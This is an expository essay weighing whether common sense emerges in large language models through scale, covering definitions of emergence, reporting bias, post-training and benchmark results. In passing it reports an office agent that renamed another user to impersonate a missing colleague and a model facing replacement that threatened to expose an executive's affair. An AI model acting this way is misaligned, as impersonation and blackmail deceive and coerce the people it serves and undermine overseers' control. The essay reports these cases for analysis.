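# Common sense as an emergent property of large language models: the claim and the evidence against it

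## What the claim says: common sense, scale and emergence

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about everyday life that nearly everyone knows but people rarely state. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave the example that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He added that saying such things aloud would probably confuse or insult the listener. Researchers in artificial intelligence have wanted machines to have and use this knowledge since the 1950s, and for most of that time they tried to write it down.

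A newer view holds that common sense appears in large language models without anyone building it in, once the models are big enough and have enough text to learn from. These models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis reject the idea that common sense might "emerge" from vast quantities of data, with no separate system for reasoning about the physical world.

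The boundaries of common sense are unclear. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) point out in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* that people differ enormously in what they find commonsensical, so an answer that seems obvious to one test designer may surprise another.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which may be a word or a piece of one). van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of making one. It starts with pretraining on an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters Θ, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise the sum

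L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the next token in the text, and P is the probability the model assigned to it given the previous k tokens. The sum has no term for facts about tables or peanut butter, so if a model learns such facts, it does so because they help predict text.

Pretraining yields a base model, which is useful for little besides continuing text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then have people or another model compare its answers, and train it to give answers like the preferred ones. For mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results, they add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a passing result.

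A trained model works from its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces the next word. The context includes the user's question and the model's own earlier output. In pretraining, the true next word replaces the model's guess before the model makes another, but in use the model has to build on its own guesses. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, enters the context in the same way.

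An agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around the model a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, carries out the model's commands, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task is finished.

### McCarthy's criterion and the hand-built tradition

The classic definition of a program with common sense comes from John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). A program has common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself" a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. McCarthy did not say how wide is wide enough, so it is hard for a program to fail the criterion outright. But storing facts is not enough, because the program must draw the consequences without being asked. McCarthy's proposed program, the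 advice taker, would also carry out a command whenever its deductions ended in one.

McCarthy also held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, so researchers tried to write down common knowledge for programs to use. In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed that a committee record, in formal logic, everything ordinary people know about the physical world, with one member taking liquids, another shapes, and so on. Many admired the proposal, but the committee never met. Lenat went further. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), a computer program diagnosed his Chevy with measles in the 1980s, and he spent some forty years on Cyc, a project to give computers the knowledge that would have prevented that mistake.

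Lenat dismissed automatic learning as a "free-lunch" tactic because, he argued, a program can learn only at the fringe of what it already knows. To learn from the sentence "The box is in the pen", it must work out that this pen is an enclosure, which requires knowing roughly how big boxes and pens are. People therefore had to supply the first million facts by hand. By 1995 this had taken a person-century and produced about a million axioms, most of them true only by default. For example, you cannot see people's hearts, except during surgery. By 2017 Cyc held some 24.5 million rules and assertions, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), its reception outside Lenat's company was lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed, and research moved to deep learning.

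After that, the idea that common sense "comes with scale" was understandably appealing. It also had a precedent, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton named the bitter lesson. As *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarises it, general methods with more computing power eventually beat programs that relied on human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This precedent gives the claim some support, but a chess program can be scored by its wins and a speech recogniser by the words it gets right, whereas nobody has a comparable score for good sense.

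### Having, applying, acting

People use "common sense" for at least three different things, and a machine could have one and lack the others.

A language model may simply have commonsense knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the rule that uncovered things outdoors get wet when it rains. A model that answers correctly when asked what rain does to a sofa on the lawn has at least this piece of knowledge.

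Applying the knowledge unprompted is harder, because the question leaves out the fact that decides the answer. Marcus and Davis discuss TheAgentCompany, a simulated office in which researchers gave 2024 agents ordinary clerical jobs. One job was to write answers to a ".docx" file, and the agent failed because it wrote plain text into it. The same model could very probably have explained, if asked, that the extension belongs to Microsoft Word, but it did not use that fact when doing the job. Several later experiments asked models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a question that also leaves out the deciding fact.

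Common sense also has to guide action over a long task, when circumstances change and earlier steps may have been mistakes. Lenat and Marcus imagine someone who hears that the President is flying into town, plans a different route for the next day, then learns from the evening news that the visit is off and changes back. They also want a reasoner to pause partway through a problem, consider how well its tactic is working and drop it if necessary. An agent in the simulated office did not do this. When it could not find the colleague it had to question on the company's chat system, it renamed another user to match. Each step has some logic to it, but no sane employee would do this.

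Practical common sense consists of applying everyday knowledge, by noticing which facts bear on a decision, and acting on those facts, which includes stopping when something is plainly wrong. The following sections treat having knowledge, applying it and acting on it separately, because writers on both sides often present evidence about one as if it settled another. McCarthy's criterion requires application, so a perfect quiz score would not meet it.

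### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of emergence in machine learning. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. "Larger" refers to scale, which covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. On a graph of test score against scale, the score for an emergent ability stays flat, near the level of guessing, and then climbs.

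Three-digit addition is a common example of emergence. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* also lists abilities closer to common sense, including tests of physical intuition, everyday social situations (Social IQa) and causal judgement. Performance on the first two rose above chance in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, while causal judgement required a model three times that size. Techniques can emerge too. Wei and colleagues report that prompting for a chain of thought helped with mathematical word problems only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. They expect better training data to lower such thresholds.

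An example from the same paper supports the case for scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without the redesign they had suggested. When someone points to a task that models cannot do, believers in scale can therefore reply that a larger model may be able to do it.

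Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are, because some of them smooth out when a test gives partial credit. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if every jump were real. They argue that in the science of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new, much shorter description of it is enough, whether or not the change was sudden. The standard example is water, whose flow can be predicted from pressure and total mass without tracking the position and momentum of each molecule. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if the model succeeds at a task and a new, compressed representation inside the network accounts for that success.

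They also distinguish two settings for emergence. "Knowledge-out" emergence is complex behaviour that arises from simple parts following simple rules, as with molecules. "Knowledge-in" emergence occurs in systems that draw their structure from a complex environment, as brains and economies do. Language models are knowledge-in systems, since training adjusts every parameter to fit an immense quantity of human writing. This makes emergence harder to establish from outside, because if the writing already contains an ability, training may just have copied it piece by piece.

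So the two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same curve. Suppose that scores on the physical-intuition test stay at chance up to some model size and then rise sharply. Wei and colleagues would call this emergence. Krakauer and colleagues would first need to know what kind of network produced the curve. It could be one that has formed a compact internal model of how solid objects rest on and block each other, or one that has stored so many particular cases that most test questions resemble one of them. Krakauer and colleagues compare the jump to a computer program that works only once the programmer has written its last piece, so that its performance leaps even though nothing has emerged.

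The verdicts can also come apart in the other direction. Researchers trained a network on nothing but legal moves in the board game Othello and found inside it what looked like a representation of the board. This is a candidate for emergence in the strict sense although nobody had scaled anything up. (It remains a candidate. A later study described the representation as a bag of heuristics, and the evidence that the network relies on it to predict moves is weak.)

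Even someone who only wants correct answers has reason to care whether a language model has learned a compact model of how things work or a store of cases, because everyday situations vary without end. A compact model should carry over to a situation that nobody has written about, while a store of cases should fail there, perhaps badly. A test full of familiar situations cannot show which it has learned. Wei places a similar emphasis on correct answers when discussing partial credit in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*: a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a near miss is no help. Below, "emergence" has Wei and colleagues' sense unless otherwise noted.

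### Weak, middle and strong forms of the claim

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The first holds that a model's prediction error on fresh data falls as a power law of computing power, error = a·Cᵏ, with k between about −0.07 and −0.35 in the early measurements. Ten times the computing power then cuts the error by between 15% and 55%. This can be tested and could turn out false. The second version holds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They object that this claim has little content because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or at what size, so no result could refute it.

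This problem can be fixed by specifying what is expected to improve. The three-part division of common sense gives three versions of the claim, each stronger than the one before.

The weak form of the claim is that language models gain commonsense knowledge as they get larger. If so, larger models should do better on direct questions about everyday life and approach the level of ordinary people. A plateau well below that level would count against the claim. Even critics such as Marcus and Davis accept part of it. They allow that language models arguably have knowledge "of some form", but criticize how the models reason about objects that persist in time and interact in space.

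The middle form holds that scale also brings the ability to use that knowledge. It predicts that larger models will more often base their answers on everyday facts that the prompt doesn't mention, and that hints will help less as models grow because there will be fewer errors to correct. The answer must also change when the fact no longer applies, so a model that always recommends driving does not show an understanding of car washes. If the largest models still need the hint, that is evidence against the middle form but not the weak one.

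The strong form of the claim is that scale brings sound judgement in action. Larger models working on long tasks should notice when an approach has gone wrong and abandon it, and they should make fewer plainly senseless mistakes, without special training for this or outside checks. The most damaging evidence against this form would be a very capable model that states the facts that should stop it and then carries on.

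### Scale or post-training?

All three forms of the claim are about scale, which makes them awkward to test on recent models. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on post-training to produce "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces these models' abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning and to search while answering. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that mid-sized models with specialised training data and reinforcement learning frequently match or beat far larger ones, and that without such training the gains from size level off.

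A defender of the claim can answer that reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so this is still scale. That is partly right, but it changes the claim. The original attraction was that common sense would come as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone aiming at it. If it comes because developers rewarded a model for checking its work or backing out of dead ends, then they did aim at something close to it, and the benefit should be greatest in the kinds of task they rewarded. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, which is not true of everyday judgements such as what to do about a sofa in the rain.

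A new generation of models usually differs from the last in several of these respects at once, and van Duijn and colleagues note that commercial developers seldom publish their full training procedure. Comparing one year's model with the next can therefore show that common sense has improved, but not why. Models of different sizes from one family, trained the same way, provide a much better test of scale.

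## Reasons to expect common sense from text, and reasons not to

### The by-product argument

The main reason to expect a language model to develop common sense without anyone building it in is that common sense helps in predicting text. Suppose a woman in a story leaves a tub of ice cream on the back seat of her car and spends a hot afternoon with her sister. Almost any reader would complete the sentence "When she comes back, the ice cream has" with "melted". A program that only counted which words tend to follow which would have little to go on, because the clue is in an earlier sentence and probably nobody has written this exact passage before. A program with some grasp of heat and time would get this story right, along with many others. Training lowers the total error across all of them, so it should favour the second program.

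Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the argument its best-known form in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said. He granted that this is statistics, but argued that the statistics come from people, who have thoughts, feelings and habits, so a network that compresses their writing well enough has to capture some of that. He thought that a network asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do might even extrapolate to someone more sensible than anybody whose writing it was trained on.

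The last step is the weakest. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog essay, accepts that a large body of text is good circumstantial evidence about the minds that wrote it, and that a learner could in principle recover their ways of thinking. But it argues that prediction and truth go together only up to a point, beyond which better predictors reproduce people's errors more accurately. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. This is arguably less of a problem for common sense than for medicine, since most people are right about everyday matters.

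A perfect predictor would need common sense, or something that does the same job. But nobody has a perfect predictor, and the argument doesn't show how close to perfect a model must be. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a critical essay, makes this objection and quotes Gwern, a prominent writer on scaling, who called the argument "logically impeccable" but also said it felt "too much like a magic trick". Many algorithms that can do anything in principle do very little in practice. According to the essay, enthusiasts actually rely on past results, above all the fact that GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2. Gwern's own *Scaling Hypothesis* reports that GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and trained only to predict the next word, could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from a college entrance test when given a few examples in the prompt.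 The case for scale therefore depends less on the argument about perfect prediction than on extrapolation from imperfect models.

### People leave out the obvious

An older objection is that text gives a distorted picture of everyday life. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) examined word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" some fifteen times as often as "was on time". Writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile. Gordon and Van Durme call this gap between the world and its description reporting bias. Even Lenat's hand-built Cyc had this problem, and once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous because the only people from that period in its database were famous.

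The bias comes from how people normally converse. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, so people mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also prefer interesting subjects. A machine with common sense would need to know that you can't grab something out of reach and that a solid object can't be in two places at once, but people hardly ever state such facts because everyone learns them before learning to talk.

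Text can still contain evidence of facts it doesn't state, and Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two. The "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only to someone who expects dropped glasses to break. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some. Earlier programs needed hand-written patterns to find such sentences. A language model is trained on all of them, since it has to predict every word, including the "but", and this is probably the best reply to the objection.

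In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested the reply on models of the time, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compared the models' scores for actions such as blinking, eating and dying with how often these happen in an American's life, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Raw word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so the models matched real frequencies less closely than the counts did. The models did better on some common actions, including blinking and eating, but overestimated the frequency of rare ones such as dying even more than the text did.

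Shwartz and Choi also asked GPT-2 what happens after a man turns on a faucet. In one setting it described water flowing into the bathtub, and in another the man's blood spraying everywhere. They then tried the trick with "but" by having models judge how plausible it sounded that an expected result had not occurred. This usually lowered accuracy, because the models associated onions with watering eyes, for example, and the word "not" had little effect on their judgments. Shwartz and Choi concluded that the models had learned some facts nobody had stated, but also amplified the bias towards the sensational.

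The largest model in that study had about 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran a similar test on models with up to 540 billion, using the typical colours of 521 objects. Colour is a useful test because "green banana" is far more frequent in books than "yellow banana", though bananas are typically yellow. An earlier study, *The World of an Octopus* (2021), had found that small models followed the text more closely than human perception. For objects with one typical colour, guessing from word counts is right 44% of the time. Given five examples, the smallest GPT-3 model was right 20% of the time and the largest 82%.

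The correlations are better evidence than the scores. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, the correlation between its answers and human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. If the larger model were only copying the bias more closely, the correlations would have moved in the opposite directions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model may instead have memorised longer passages that give the true colour, which counts over short stretches of text would miss. Either way, the model had the fact, so this is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, that scale brings commonsense knowledge, though only for one simple kind of it.

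In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found that more data does not remove the bias everywhere. They studied models that learn from captioned images. People rarely write that a cat is to the left of a dog, or that a ball in the air will fall, and Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of two billion use spatial relations in a way that matches the image. They tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with different sizes and amounts of training. More computing power did not improve the models' accuracy on spatial or temporal relations. It helped with counting, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. On captions containing "not", the models scored about 12%, while guessing would give 25%, apparently because the word had no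 effect on their answers.

Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues had annotators describe 100 images under standard instructions, two captions mentioned what came before or after the scene, compared with 44 when the instructions asked for this. They also trained an existing model further on 26,000 examples rich in counting, which raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%. That gain from counting examples is modest, and OpenCLIP is a poor stand-in for a chatbot because it does not predict words. Commercial models from 2024 did well on most of the tests, with negation the main exception. But their makers had also invested in better data, so their success does not show that scale was responsible.

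The two results are compatible if unstated facts differ in how much they affect the rest of the text. The colour of bananas affects many sentences about ripeness, paint and fruit bowls, even when nobody states it. Whether a particular cat sat to the left of a particular dog affects nothing else in the caption. More text of the same kind should therefore help models learn the first sort of fact, but the second requires collecting different data.

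### What the average loss hides

Another objection concerns the quantity that pretraining reduces. This is the average prediction loss, which is the sum given earlier with its sign reversed and divided by the number of tokens N:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that one word in a million is decisive, in the sense that it separates a sensible continuation from a foolish one, such as whether an electrician in a story switches the power off or leaves it on. A model gives the sensible word a probability of 0.1. Further training raises this to 0.9, so that a model which was nearly always wrong about such cases is now nearly always right. The average loss falls by

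(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 1,000,000 = 2.197 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000022 nats.

A model could lower its loss just as much by raising the probability of every word in the text from 0.5 to 0.5000011. The other improvement might save the electrician's life, but someone who watched only the loss could not tell the two apart.

The model can still learn the decisive word. A one-in-a-million case turns up a million times in a trillion tokens, and each time the correction is large, because training raises the right word's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, a difference of 0.9 here. But the calculation does show that the loss weights a mistake by how often it occurs in text, whereas people weigh it by its consequences.

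Defenders of scale reply that the loss keeps falling as models grow, so larger models must be learning something that smaller ones have not. Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns separate chunks of knowledge, starting with those that are useful most often. If the k-th chunk is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and learning any chunk reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is needed, then the loss left to remove after the first n chunks shrinks roughly as n^−α. This matches the power law that researchers observe. The account also explains how a single skill can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise attributes the smooth curve to natural data, which contain ever rarer features for larger models to learn.

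If this is right, models do learn rare pieces of common sense as they scale, but late and only with a very large increase in scale. With α at 0.1, for example, halving the remaining loss takes about a thousand times as many chunks. The order of learning depends on frequency in text, so a model learns trivia that many people write about before it learns a precaution that hardly anyone mentions.

Lower loss is also a less reliable sign of better behaviour than talk of "scaling laws" suggests. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that the clear laws apply only to loss on text of the same kind as the training text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds little agreement on how to predict performance on tasks, and cautions against assuming that it improves linearly.

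Developers need not wait for rare cases to turn up in text, because in post-training they can turn the electrician example into an exercise and reward the right answer as heavily as they like. This removes the problem of the tiny average, but only for cases someone thinks of. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Sutskever told Patel that companies had whole teams producing new training exercises. He suspected that they took inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests on which they wanted to look good. Everyday life has no such list of exercises, and common sense largely means coping with situations that nobody has anticipated.

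### Reading about the world and acting in it

A person who has read every book on sailing still lacks something that a sailor has, and *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Mumford observes that people take about twenty years to become competent agents. Around the age of four or five, children begin to remember that certain words led to a fight, and to look ahead. The ability to make plans with sub-plans or fallback options matures only in adolescence. He connects both developments with the growth of myelin, the insulation around the long nerve fibres that join the sensory areas of the brain to the frontal lobe. Throughout these years, other people correct children's mistakes, often ones that no reading would have prepared them for.

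Mumford's remedy is to train AI through apprenticeship. An AI office assistant should start by learning its colleagues' jobs and personalities, and keep the whole history of its work in mind, "especially its mistakes". He proposes an architecture named after Shesha, a many-headed serpent of Hindu mythology. Its body is a single language model, and each head is a planning module for a different job. He doubts that ordinary deep learning can choose sequences of actions, and suggests using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's approach instead. In that approach, a network reduces each image to the few factors that matter for movement, learns to predict how an action will change them, and then searches for actions that lead to the desired state. Mumford concedes that training data for social situations may be the biggest obstacle, and wonders whether novels could provide it.

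The comparison with children has limits. A toddler starts with no text, while a language model starts with far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, so we can infer little from a child's timetable about how much correction the model still needs. But reading about someone else's mistake is still different from experiencing the consequences of one's own.

Marcus and Davis think that models lack a dependable way to represent objects more than they lack experience. In Davis's experiments in late 2024, an OpenAI model described an astronaut seeing the Earth from the far side of the moon, and confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. Marcus and Davis say that developers can fix any one such error, but that new ones keep turning up. This is hard to assess without a count, since any system makes some errors and what matters is whether they become rarer. The two want researchers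 to work directly on reasoning about objects in space and time. Their own attempt was a logical model of containers, designed to cope with incomplete information. They describe it as "hardly elegant", and it covers a very small part of the problem.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, notes that a mouse moves around obstacles and avoids traps with no language, no huge training set and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours. He infers that intelligence begins with a built-in ability to model the world and choose actions by their likely results, and that language comes later and extends it. In his view, the scaling approach reverses this order and so produces uneven results. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard American mathematics contest for high-school students but less than 75% on one for children of eight or nine.

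Tenenbaum would still use a language model, but for less of the reasoning. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked people which colour would mostly fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model translated the description into a short program with random elements, and a simulated physics engine ran the program several times. The averaged results came close to people's answers, with no training on the task. A newer prototype also writes its own model of the situation. Given the information that an athlete caught a stomach virus between rounds, it infers how this might affect strength and effort, adds the new factor to its program and recalculates.

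This is the most developed of the four alternatives, but Tenenbaum calls it preliminary. Researchers wrote at least part of the code in the domains where it works best. Marcus and Davis also object that simulation works well only when the task is to predict something, an accurate model and accurate measurements are available, and a precise answer is useful. Predicting how blocks will fall meets those conditions fairly well, but deciding whether to mention a colleague's divorce at lunch does not. The newer prototype partly addresses this objection by building a rough model for each situation, but it relies on a language model to suggest which factors are relevant, and identifying those is a large part of practical common sense.

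Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, also denies that scale is enough, but she proposes training on more language, in the form of written commonsense knowledge. She argues that everyday conclusions are provisional. For example, two monsters running down a tunnel seem to be in a chase until someone mentions that they are practising a dance. She also argues that formal logic handles such revisions badly and never covers enough cases. Her group therefore wrote ATOMIC, a collection of 1.3 million everyday facts and rules in plain English, and trained a language model on it. The resulting system, COMET, could handle cases that were not in ATOMIC. Given an example that Marcus had used against language models, in which Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET inferred that Gary wanted to start a fire. The group also trained a system on a similar collection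 of 1.7 million examples of moral judgements. It reached 80–92% accuracy, as judged by people, compared with 52% for GPT-3 without such training.

One of Choi's examples supports the believers in scale more than she allows. Researchers later extracted a collection like ATOMIC from GPT-3, and it was larger, better and more varied than the human-written one. Much of the knowledge must already have been in the network, but GPT-3 lacked a reliable way of bringing it out, so its developers turned to post-training.

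Developers have since trained models by having them act, applying the reinforcement learning described earlier to runs of perhaps thousands of steps. Sutskever said in 2025, citing posts on Twitter, that companies now used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The objection that models only read is therefore out of date. Floridi and colleagues argue that a language model proposes explanations without checking them against reality, but they concede that other systems can do the checking. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message has such a system.

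Correction can still teach a model the wrong lesson. If developers grade only the result, a run that succeeds despite a reckless step reinforces that step along with the rest. Sutskever's preferred improvement is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that the last move was bad without finishing the game. A value function like this would give a model something close to the sense that makes a person stop halfway through a job because it feels wrong.

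He was also much less confident than in 2023 about how well what models learn carries over to new situations. Models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he said, and he compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while a classmate practises for 100, does nearly as well and has the better career. He described a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, apologises, then fixes the second but brings back the first. One of his explanations was that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. If so, training meant to make up for models' lack of experience in acting could weaken their common sense when they act, at least outside the tasks that developers chose.

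### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

A 2023 dispute bears on how much a model's understanding can be expected to achieve. People worried about advanced AI had long told stories of machines that carry out a request literally, with terrible results. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in an online essay that GPT-4 had weakened part of this worry. When asked whether a way of carrying out a request would be acceptable, GPT-4 usually answers much as a sensible person would. In his view, developers now had a good part of the human judgement that many had expected to be very hard to write down, in a form they could consult.

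Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the worry, and others replied that they had always expected a capable machine to understand people perfectly well and do something other than what they wanted. Barnett answered that a usable statement of what people want is an achievement in itself, even if getting a machine to act on it is a further problem. He said he was not accusing them of having predicted that machines would be stupid. The two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggested, because both accepted that a machine could know what people want without being moved to act on it.

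People show the same gap. Sutskever recalled a patient who lost his emotions after a brain injury. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Mumford sees a lack of social understanding in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model that was about to be replaced threatened to reveal an executive's affair. But blackmail works only if the blackmailer understands what the victim fears, so the model misused what was, if anything, a good grasp of people.

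The by-product argument allows for this. To predict text, a model has to anticipate both careful and careless people, and it would predict novels badly if it made every character prudent. Perfect prediction would therefore require the model to be able to predict what a sensible person would do, but wouldn't make it behave like one. Whom the model resembles in use depends on the prompt and on post-training. So reasoning about pretraining supports the weak form of the claim fairly well, the middle form somewhat, and the strong form hardly at all. The disagreement also depends on quantities that only testing can measure, such as how large a model must be before it accounts for an unstated fact, or how far what it learns from programming carries over to running a shop.

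## Common-sense test scores as models grew

The best evidence that common sense comes with scale is a long rise in scores on multiple-choice tests that people find easy. One early design is the Winograd schema, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues described in 2012. A typical item asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big". If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. To get both right, a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than the case it goes into.

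Later tests apply the same idea to thousands of questions. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used four of them:

- WinoGrande has sentences with two candidates for a gap. Someone finds the way home with a GPS and a map, then gets lost when one of them "got turned off".
- HellaSwag has short scenes with four possible endings. A woman stands outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The makers of the test threw out wrong endings that were too easy to spot.
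- PIQA has practical tasks with two proposed methods, only one of which is correct. The right way to make Halloween lanterns is to draw ghost faces on empty milk bottles and put a candle in each.
- Social IQa has three answers to questions about people, such as how Jordan feels after leaving all the food for a camping trip at home.

A base model only continues text, so testers have to work out its choice from probabilities. Hoffmann and colleagues took the question x and computed a score for each possible answer y, made up of n tokens:

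score(y | x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

### One family of models, six sizes

Hoffmann and colleagues gave the four tests to six versions of DeepMind's Gopher, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. All six learned from the same collection of text, from which the developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the tests. Differences in their scores therefore come from size, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of the weak form of the claim.

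Scores rose with size on all four tests. On HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, the six models scored 28%, 34%, 44%, 57%, 70% and 79%. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the three smallest scored 51% or 52% and the others scored 58%, 65% and 71%. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly chose Adam, who loved dogs, over Jason, who feared them, as the one who petted the poodle. All six models got some of the same easy items wrong. For example, when Sarah beat Tanya until she was unrecognisable, they all chose Tanya as the one who went to jail.

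The researchers then ran the tests again without the questions. They dropped x from the formula, so each model's choice was the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. If a test depends on the question, the models should do no better than guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Smallest model | Largest model | Largest model, answers only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 28.0% | 79.1% | 57.0% | 95% |
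| WinoGrande | 50% | 51.3% | 71.1% | 50.8% | 94% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 42.0% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 84% |
| PIQA | 50% | 62.6% | 80.5% | 73.2% | 95% |

On PIQA, the largest model could pick the right method almost three-quarters of the time without knowing what the method was for. Seeing the task added only 7.3 points. The answers-only score on HellaSwag also grew with size, from 25.8% to 57.0%, so part of the apparent progress there came from getting better at spotting the likely answer without the question. The benefit of seeing the question still grew on all four tests between the smallest and the largest model, from 2.2 to 22.1 points on HellaSwag, from 2.8 to 20.3 on WinoGrande, from 6.5 to 13.9 on Social IQa and from 2.4 to 7.3 on PIQA.

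Subtracting the answers-only score is probably a little harsh. Hoffmann and colleagues treat correct answers chosen without the question as a sign that models rely on superficial cues, such as the habits of the people who wrote the answers. But a model may also reject a method because it would never work for anything, which takes some knowledge of the world. WinoGrande avoids this problem because its answers-only score stayed at the level of guessing throughout, and the large models clearly improved on that test.

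Hoffmann and colleagues nevertheless concluded that size alone would not bring models to human level in the near future. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters. By extending the line, they estimated that human-level accuracy would take 1.4 trillion parameters on HellaSwag, about 100 trillion on PIQA, over 2,000 trillion on WinoGrande and more than a million trillion on Social IQa. A rival model with 530 billion parameters, nearly twice Gopher's size, scored only one or two points higher on the three tests for which they had its results.

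In the same study, scores also depended heavily on the scoring formula and question format. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.5% on HellaSwag with the best combination and 50.8% with the worst. That gap is about twice the gain from making the model forty times larger, so two published scores may differ because of the test setup rather than the models.

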